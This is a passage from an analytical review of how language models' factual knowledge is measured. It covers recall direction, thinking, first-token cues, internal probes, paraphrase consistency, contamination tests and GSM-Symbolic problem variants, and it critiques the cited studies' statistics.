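For comparison, they also scored each child's name after the parent's, as the original question requires. That score rewards names that are common in any text, so they subtracted the name's score after the neutral words "The child is". In principle this should make the two methods agree. By Bayes' theorem,

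$$\log P(p \mid c) = \log P(c \mid p) - \log P(c) + \log P(p),$$

and the last term is the same for every candidate. They compared the methods on 512 parents, without first checking whether the teachers knew the facts. Each list had 64 names including the right one, so a blind guess would succeed less than 2% of the time. The figures are the percentage of correct choices.

| Other names on the list | Child to parent | Parent to child, corrected | Parent to child, tuned correction |
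|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 87.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Similar in spelling | 71.3 | 55.9 | 57.2 |

Recognition was thus much better with child-to-parent scores. For Dosamantes, the child-to-parent score picked her daughter Paulina Rubio from 17 candidates. The uncorrected parent-to-child score picked Diego Luna, and the corrected one picked Odiseo Bichir. Shared surnames did not fully explain the advantage, since it remained when the parent and child had different ones. But the corrected parent-to-child scores were far above chance, so some information was available in that direction too.

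Seo and Lim then tested 1,024 facts in which the parent was well known and the child had no English Wikipedia article. This time the parent-to-child sentence scored better. The two sets also differed in people's time periods and kinds of names, so fame may not be the only cause. A likely explanation for the change is that text usually starts from the person it is about. Many of WikiProfile's facts similarly start from the subject of a Wikipedia page. In a reverse multiple-choice question, that subject is one of the options, so the model can start from it and check the fact in the familiar direction.

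None of this proves that GPT-5 makes such a check when it reads four options. Seo and Lim ran the teachers separately on every candidate and compared the scores, whereas a model answering WikiProfile without thinking would have to do the equivalent internally. Models also do not always check when they could. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, they scored near chance on description-first facts. Still, the multiple-choice results are compatible with one-way storage, so they do not show that the models store the association in both directions.

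The encoding tests do not fill this gap, because both require the model to supply the object. When GPT-5 completes the sentence about Love and Money with "Bobby Paterson", it demonstrates the link from the band to the bassist. If it then cannot name the band when given the bassist, it could have failed to recall an encoded fact, but it could equally have never formed the link from bassist to band. The experiments on separate storage described earlier also do not settle which explanation is right for models like GPT-5.

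### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most on the questions that models found hardest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which closed part of the gap between them, though popular facts had less room to improve.

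These questions require no calculation or chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make responses more varied, so the right one comes up more often by chance. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it may help the model recall the stored answer, perhaps by first writing down related details, such as a band's early history in Manchester.

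They tested the first explanation by checking how consistent the correct answers were. If thinking only added variety, a model that had given the same wrong answer eight times might now be right twice, but it would not become right seven or eight times out of eight. In models trained to use thinking, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the number of questions with consistently correct answers rose. The researchers prompted the Gemma 3 models, which have no such training, to reason step by step. These models became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time, as the variety explanation predicts.

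To separate inference from recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts a model had encoded with facts it had not. In models trained to use thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model didn't know without it, but less than 20% of the facts the model had not encoded. They take this as evidence that thinking improves access to stored answers. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that never learned a fact will often lack related facts too, and would then have little to infer the answer from.

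For reverse questions, a model could also use its thinking to list names until one fits, as suggested earlier for fine-tuned models. Each step would use a link in the direction the model learned. The narrower gap is therefore no better evidence that the model stores facts in both directions than the multiple-choice scores are.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that thinking let models answer simple factual questions that they could almost never get right without it. They identify two mechanisms. Generating more tokens gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and writing down related facts can prime it for the right one. The second mechanism carries a risk, because when a model invented facts in its thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. The researchers improved accuracy by favouring thinking whose factual statements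 were all correct.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It concludes that, by default, the models do not think as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve this. A tester who compares a model's scores with and without thinking therefore measures what the model recalls with one way of thinking, which may be less than it could recall with another.

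### Supplying the first token of the answer

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open-weight models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. This cue reveals much less than a list of options, because the model still has to produce the rest of the answer.

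The tests used TriviaQA and two other sets of English questions, leaving out answers with only one token because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. The models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same proportion of them.

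A correct first token is also a hint. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Larger hints do seem to help more. On a set of questions in seven languages, the correct first token raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 20.3 points in English but only 8.9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Random first tokens lowered every model's accuracy, and wrong but plausible ones lowered Llama 3.1's. This shows that the content of the token matters, but that would also be true if the models were guessing from a hint.

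In another comparison, Sok and colleagues took the most probable first tokens for each question, up to a total probability of 95%, and had the model complete each one. For 57% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B, none of these tokens could begin the correct answer. The cue corrected 40.4% of those errors, while the best of the model's own completions was right for 24.8%. These completions could still be right because some questions accept several forms of an answer. The cue therefore led the model to answers it would almost never have started by itself, but these are also the cases where the cue gives the most information.

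They therefore designed a control that gives the model an equally plausible wrong hint. They paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They looked at pairs where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of 2.7. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so the right hints could not have an advantage just because their tokens were easier to continue.

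Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer in 74% of cases after the correct token and in 78% after the wrong one. It therefore followed either hint quite readily. But it continued the correct token with more confidence in 66.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The other three models in this test scored between 60% and 65%. We can turn these figures into a rough estimate of recognition. If a model recognises the correct start in a share $r$ of cases and its confidence is random in the rest, then

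$$r + \frac{1 - r}{2} = 0.667,$$

and $r$ is one third. At 60%, it is one fifth. The models did recognise correct starts, but a substantial part of the gain from cueing probably comes from the hint.

Llama 3.1 8B was also too poor at recognizing correct answers to do without the cue. When the researchers had it try 36 possible first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two thirds of the questions. But the model could rarely select a correct answer, because it was usually more confident in its original one.

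Sok and colleagues also found evidence that the weights hold many of these answers. They sampled 16 responses with written reasoning from the same model, and at least one was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They say Calderon and colleagues use the same test for encoding, but WikiProfile excludes thinking from its encoding tests and requires most graded answers to be right. One success in 16 is a much easier standard and could be a lucky guess. The questions also have no reverse versions, so the results do not show whether giving the model a first token would remove the gap between directions.

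### Answers a model can rank but not generate

A more direct way to look for stored facts is to examine the network's internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether this activity contains more factual knowledge than a model's outputs reveal. They define knowledge by how well a scoring method $S$ ranks possible answers to a question $q$. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde{a}$, then

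$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right].$$

A $K$ of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. If a score based on the model's internal activity gives a higher $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities, the model has "hidden knowledge."

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question confusing. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B ranked them as follows:

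| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The researchers trained the probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used other questions for this and made sure that these did not reveal the test facts, so the probe could not have learned from its own training who makes the bus.

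The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe had a higher $K$ than any output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. Among the output-based scores, asking the model whether an answer was true always worked best, so these models too were better at confirming an answer than at producing it.

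For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated it once. Some of these successes could be chance, since a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first. Chance alone would produce this many if there were typically about five wrong candidates per question. That seems unlikely for spouses or authors, where the model can guess many names, but more plausible for manufacturers. The probe's training should, if anything, have worked against these answers. Its examples of correct answers were the model's first choices, so a probe that had merely learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked these low.

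The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised this by 2.5 points, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been another 8.3 points higher, at 32.0%, if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context, such as a passage like those in WikiProfile, could help a model recall such hidden facts. This is plausible, but the two studies tested different models and facts, and neither applied both methods to the same facts. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question and always asked for the object of the fact. Their probe might rank Volvo first among possible makers of the B58 and still fail to pick out the B58 from a list of buses when the question names Volvo.

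## Paraphrases of the same question

Many of the tests so far ask each question in only one wording, so an odd phrase could make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is. ParaRel measured this effect in older models that fill gaps in sentences. To test chat models, which answer whole questions in their own words, researchers usually have a second language model paraphrase each question several times, then compare the tested model's answers.

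Concern about wording predates chatbots. *Same Question, Different Answers* recounts that in 2019 Gan and Ng found reading-comprehension systems were less accurate on paraphrased questions. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's formatting changed a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points in the most extreme case. The models they tested are now about three years old.

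### Making and checking a set

If a paraphrase changes what the question asks, a model may be right to change its answer. *Same Question, Different Answers*, which tests 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, therefore puts each paraphrase through several checks. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, first rewrites the question under a randomly chosen instruction, such as to reorder the clauses or to sound more casual. A filter then measures

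$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of words the two questions share}}{\text{number of words in the shorter question}}$$

and discards the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more. "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where did Oasis play their first show?" share five words, and the shorter question has seven. The overlap is 0.71, so the paraphrase survives.

Next, GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the two questions ask for the same thing and make the same assumptions. A smaller model trained to detect entailment (whether one text follows from another) then compares the questions in both directions, and the paraphrase must score at least 0.75 each way. Testing both directions matters because a paraphrase can lose a detail without contradicting the original. The Oasis pair has this problem because "In Manchester" is a fair answer to the second question but does not name a club,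 so a grader who expects "the Boardwalk" might mark it wrong.

Finally, five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school word problems). Longer questions with more conditions are probably harder to paraphrase without changing the meaning.

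### Several scores from one table

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases, and gets these invented results:

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
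| C | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in their first wording, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Average accuracy takes the share of correct wordings for each question and averages these shares:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{5}{5} + \frac{2}{5} + \frac{3}{5} + \frac{0}{5}\right) = 50\%.$$

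The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the original answer and the majority answer have different labels. This is true of questions B and C, so the rate is 50%. They are also the only two questions whose answers have conflicting labels, but the two measures can differ. For example, if the only wrong answer is to one of four paraphrases, the question has conflicting labels but no mismatch.

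Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording, which is 75% here. Strict accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every wording, which is 25%. *Same Question, Different Answers* treats best-case accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows and strict accuracy as an estimate of what it knows reliably.

### Small changes in the average

The 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers* range from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so that random sampling could not change an answer. Average accuracy was usually within about 5 points of original accuracy, and the largest difference was 7.3. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models. In the last two columns, the researchers compare the original answer with the majority answer.

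| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.4% | 12.5% |

The last two columns are percentages of different totals. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its roughly 398 right answers, or about 45 questions, and gained 7.2% of the roughly 642 it had missed, or about 46. Almost 9% of the questions changed between right and not right, but accuracy by majority answer rose by only 0.1 points.

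The researchers report that up to 23% of questions change correctness. This figure is the highest mismatch rate, and on the two factual benchmarks a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only 1.1% of the questions right, so nearly all of its changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals. The mathematical benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, and the highest mismatch rate on them was 23.3%, for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500. GPT-4.1's rate was 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K.

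The second headline figure is that up to 47% of paraphrase sets contain conflicting labels, but the underlying figures are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K questions right in the original wording and 70.0% right in every wording. At least 24% of the sets must therefore contain both a right and a wrong answer, but the reported share with conflicting labels is 15%. The true maximum may be well above 47%.

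Thinking reduced the largest Qwen3 model's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 9.5%, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA, the benchmark closest to pure recall. Four of the six Qwen3 sizes were less consistent on SimpleQA with thinking.

### Rankings and consistency

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with multiple-choice questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all six wordings to 34 models, keeping the answer options and their order the same. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

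To see what this does to scores, they created 1,000 random versions of each benchmark by choosing one wording per question. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on typical random versions. Five did about as well, and one did worse. But the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau,

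$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. Someone who only wants to know which of two models scores higher on a benchmark therefore loses little by using one wording.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, which puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. The six weakest models may all have chosen the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent, like the program that answers "London" to everything. In the paper's accuracy table, their scores are almost identical on every benchmark and close to the 25% expected from guessing.

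Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured consistency in another way. Each question has three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers every wording with the options in eight different orders, which gives an accuracy for each wording. The score for $n$ questions is

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right),$$

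where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the three accuracies for question $i$. Each additional point means that the average deviation has halved. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.186, equivalent to an average deviation of 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.428, or about 9 points.

These figures come from questions that Llama 3.1 8B had already answered inconsistently. Choi kept a question only if Llama got only one or two of its three wordings right in all eight orders, which left 3,134 of 13,068 general-knowledge questions. This selection makes Llama look especially inconsistent. It also makes it harder to interpret the results of a training method in which models practised paraphrasing a question before answering it. Llama's score rose from 2.186 to 2.629, but almost any change to the model could have raised it, since the changed model would have been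 inconsistent on different questions. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B, which were not used to select the questions, improved by only 0.19 and 0.07.

### No overall effect of phrasing in WikiProfile

In WikiProfile, by contrast, rewording made no significant difference. Calderon and colleagues compared the distribution of grades under the source-like and everyday wordings for 13 models, with and without thinking, in four pairs of tasks. This makes

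$$13 \times 2 \times 4 = 104$$

statistical tests. If wording made no difference, about five would still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none was significant.

This is consistent with the unstable answers, because a distribution of grades does not show which question got which grade. In the invented table above, the model scores 50% in every column, so comparing the columns shows no effect of wording, even though the answers to questions B and C keep changing across their rows. GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show the same pattern, with about as many answers gained as lost.

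The two designs also differ in ways that probably make WikiProfile's answers more stable. Calderon and colleagues based each grade on up to eight answers, so one unusual answer had little effect. They also rejected any fact if a search-based check found one of its questions ambiguous. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect, especially after a correction for 104 tests, but the tests do show that everyday phrasing did not put models at a large general disadvantage. This is somewhat surprising, given how strongly recall depends on direction.

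### Flawed paraphrases

The human audit suggests that a few percent of paraphrases may not be equivalent to the original, which is enough to matter when the drop in accuracy is also a few points. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs. Suppose that these were all flawed paraphrases, that GPT-4.1 got every one of them wrong, and that the other paraphrases made no difference to it. Its accuracy on the paraphrases would then be

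$$94.0\% \times (1 - 0.076) = 86.9\%.$$

It actually scored about 89%. The flawed paraphrases could therefore explain the whole drop even if a third of them did no harm.

Two other patterns in the GSM8K results suggest the same explanation. Six models scored above 93% on the original wording without thinking, and each lost 4.3 to 6.3 points on average. We would expect such similar losses if they were all failing on the same defective questions. When scored by majority answer, which a single bad paraphrase can rarely change, the six models lost less than 2 points.

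The researchers tried a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. Human agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This holds for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones the stricter filter removed a large part of an already small mismatch rate.

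Bad paraphrases distort strict accuracy the most, because a single one can make a model fail the whole set. If each of eight paraphrases independently has a 7.6% chance of being flawed, only 53% of sets will have no flawed paraphrases. A perfect model could then fail the strict test on nearly half the questions.

Lunardi and colleagues had no comparable filter and left manual checks for later. They told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model chooses how an unfinished passage continues. As evidence that their paraphrases kept the meaning, they note that the number of different answers grew steadily as they added wordings, but this number can never shrink, even if the paraphrases change the meaning. They also found an average accuracy of 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, which would also happen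 if both were equally flawed.

### The number of wordings

Best-case and strict accuracy depend on how many wordings the tester uses. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, and the wording has no effect at all. With $k$ independent attempts, best-case accuracy is $1 - 0.3^k$ and strict accuracy is $0.7^k$:

| Wordings | Best-case accuracy | Strict accuracy |
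|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 4.0% |

Real answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so the gap between the two scores grows more slowly than it would if they were. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained two small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They tested GPT-5 on questions from the SimpleQuestions benchmark that it had first answered correctly. With one of the two models, a single paraphrase led to an error on 9.8% of these questions, and at least one of five did so on 25.3%. If errors had been independent, five paraphrases would have caused at least one error on about 40%. The 9.8% and 25.3% figures are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the paraphrases were designed to cause errors. Testing only questions that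 GPT-5 first answered correctly also creates the selection effect described earlier for direct and reverse questions.

Best-case or strict scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of wordings. Average accuracy can be compared even when the number of wordings differs, because adding wordings makes it more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it.

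### Noise and lucky guesses

Part of the disagreement between wordings would also appear if the tester repeated a single wording. For a question with a share $P_l$ of answers in each category $l$, the probability that two randomly chosen answers fall in different categories is

$$D = 1 - \sum_l P_l^2.$$

*Same Question, Different Answers* reports this number, $D$, across wordings. A tester who samples answers at random could also compute it for repeated answers to the original wording. The model in the last table, which is right 70% of the time, has $D = 1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.42$ in both cases. Wording accounts only for the amount by which $D$ across wordings exceeds $D$ for repeated answers to the original wording.

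Always taking the most probable token makes the second number zero, but it can hide how unsure the model is. If a model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, it will produce the first every time until some trivial change in wording makes the other more probable. The new wording did cause the change, but the model had no firm answer to begin with. WikiProfile's eight answers per question would allow the comparison with a baseline, though its phrasing tests did not measure how much the answers to individual questions changed.

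Near-ties also affect the claim that best-case accuracy reveals hidden knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* argues that a model is unlikely to guess the capital of France by chance, so one right answer is good evidence that it knows. This is reasonable when the answer is a name that could be almost anything, but weaker when it is a year or a small number, and weaker still after nine attempts. With four options, blind guessing has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts.

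Results from training also suggest that best-case accuracy includes some luck. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on their paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, then tested it on that benchmark and on PopQA, another set of factual questions. These are the results in percent with up to eight paraphrases per question, written by DeepSeek-V3:

| Test | Training | Average over paraphrases | Best case | Strict |
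|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Before | 21.6 | 42.0 | 5.7 |
| SimpleQuestions | After | 26.3 | 36.0 | 18.3 |
| PopQA | Before | 15.9 | 26.5 | 6.1 |
| PopQA | After | 17.9 | 24.5 | 10.6 |

Average and strict accuracy rose after the training, but best-case accuracy fell. It seems more likely that the model answered more consistently, and so got fewer questions right by chance, than that the training erased facts while making the model more accurate overall. Best-case accuracy therefore probably reflects chance successes as well as stored knowledge.

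A model can also give more correct answers simply because it attempts more questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* also had models write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, which the researchers attribute to recovered knowledge. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it got a smaller share of its attempted questions right. GPT-4.1's results better support the researchers' explanation, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its incorrect ones hardly changed.

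### When a drop points to contamination

A model that has memorised a published question and its answer should do better on the published wording than on a paraphrase, so several researchers read a drop in accuracy on paraphrases as a sign of contamination. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two models with about 7 billion parameters paraphrase ARC science questions for each other. Both models' accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases. He suggests that memorisation may be partly responsible, but he did not look for the questions in any training data, and he found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information.

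Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, went further by comparing drops in accuracy with a separate measure of exposure. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 MMLU questions, once as ordinary paraphrases and once with indirect references, which describe a person or thing instead of naming it, as "the emperor defeated at Waterloo" does for Napoleon. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Between the original and indirect versions, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each.

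They also searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions and say that law and ethics were among the most exposed subjects, but their figures hardly support this. Neither subject they tested, professional law or moral scenarios, is on their list of the 15 most exposed. They infer the exposure of law and ethics from related subjects, such as accounting and philosophy respectively, with nine questions in each. Among the broad categories, the humanities were the least exposed and science and mathematics the most, yet the mathematics questions showed one of the smallest drops.

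The accuracy scores have problems too. The average for the original questions is 66.0% in the breakdown by subject but 61.5% in the breakdown by model, although both give 54.5% for the indirect versions. At least one of the averages for the originals must be wrong or come from different questions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the originals right, barely better than guessing, whereas Choi measured 85.0% for it on general-knowledge questions taken partly from MMLU. The software may have misread its answers. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, which memorising the originals cannot explain, though it had written the paraphrases itself.

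Chance could also produce some of these changes. If $b$ right answers became wrong and $c$ wrong answers became right among $n$ questions, the drop is $(b - c)/n$. With no real effect of wording, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}.$$

If 20 of 100 answers change, the standard error of the change in score is about 4.5 points, so a model's score could easily rise or fall by up to 9 points by chance. The drops of 10 to 14 points on paraphrases for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B are probably too large to be due to chance, but they could still come from flawed paraphrases. The indirect versions are also harder, because the model has to work out whom the description refers to before it can answer.

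*Same Question, Different Answers* objects more generally that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorising the original cannot cause. It concludes that what looks like contamination may partly be ordinary sensitivity to wording. This is right, but contamination is still possible when rephrasing turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. A model could have memorised a tenth of a benchmark and be unsure about much of the rest. Its answers would then change in both directions, with some extra losses on the memorised questions.

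A more informative test would apply the same paraphrasing process to old, public questions and to comparable questions written after the model's training ended, and then calculate

$$\text{drop on public questions} - \text{drop on new questions}.$$

Flawed or awkward paraphrases should lower accuracy on both sets by similar amounts, so a positive difference between the two drops would be much better evidence of memorisation than a drop alone. Lunardi and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison between benchmarks of different ages. Somewhat more models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33 and not significant. The comparison could hardly have been decisive, because it covered six benchmarks, all released between 2017 and 2020 and so older than every model tested.

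## Altered versions of familiar problems

Writing new questions that match an old benchmark is slow, so testers who suspect memorisation often use variants of the published ones instead. They alter problems in three main ways, shown here on an invented example:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sara buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 4 pens, and shares the rest equally among 7 friends. How many does each friend get? | 8 |
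| New name and numbers | Omar buys 6 boxes of 15 pens, keeps 6 pens, and shares the rest equally among 12 friends. How many does each friend get? | 7 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original problem, plus "Three of the pens are slightly shorter than the others." | 8 |
| Changed condition | Sara buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 4 pens, and shares the rest among 7 friends, giving each friend one more than the friend before. How many does the first friend get? | 5 |

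The original method of multiplying, subtracting and then dividing still works when only the name and numbers change, but it fails when the condition changes. If the first friend gets $a$ pens, the seven friends together get $7a + 21$. There are 56 pens to share, so $a$ is 5. A model that answers 8 has probably applied the original method, but one that answers 6 may just find the new problem harder.

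### One hundred templates

The best-known test with new names and numbers uses GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned earlier. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its problems into templates. A template for the pens problem could read "[Name] buys $b$ boxes of $p$ pens, keeps $k$ pens, and shares the rest equally among $f$ friends", with the answer

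$$\frac{bp - k}{f}.$$

It also needs conditions. There must be more than $k$ pens, and $f$ must divide $bp - k$ exactly so that each person gets a whole number of pens. A program then fills in names and numbers that meet the conditions and calculates each answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem, 5,000 in all, and divided them into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem. They checked ten variants of each problem by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 25 models, prompting them with eight worked examples to reason step by step. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models in percent. Its last two columns show results for harder variants with two extra clauses and for variants with an irrelevant clause.

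| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 had lower average scores on versions with new names and numbers than on the original problems. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues see contamination as one possible reason, and suggest more broadly that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

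Some of the figures look wrong. In five cases, a base model and its chat version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants. Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50.0% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, the largest drop, but its chat version also scored 25.6% on the variants, and it got only 33.0% on the originals.

Scores also varied from set to set. The best and worst sets for Gemma 2 9B were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues regard as a sign of fragile reasoning. But some variation is unavoidable if a model is right only part of the time. If Gemma had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of

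$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791 \times 0.209}{100}} = 4.1\%.$$

The actual figure was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver should get either every variant of a problem right or every variant wrong, depending on whether it understands the problem. By that standard, any variation in correctness within a template is a failure, even if it fits a model of chance well.

The extra clauses make problems harder. In one example, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that. One added clause lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills above \$10. A 60-minute call then costs \$18. Accuracy fell faster with the second clause than with the first, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as further evidence of imitation. However, they acknowledge that a clause can add more than one step, so the two drops in accuracy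 are hard to compare. Longer problems are also harder for anyone, so a lower score on them provides little evidence about memory.

### Details that do not matter

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185.

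Worked examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave each model a prompt with eight solved variants of the same problem that lacked the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Several models did no better, but others improved a lot, including some that were weaker on the ordinary problems. The researchers do not explain why.

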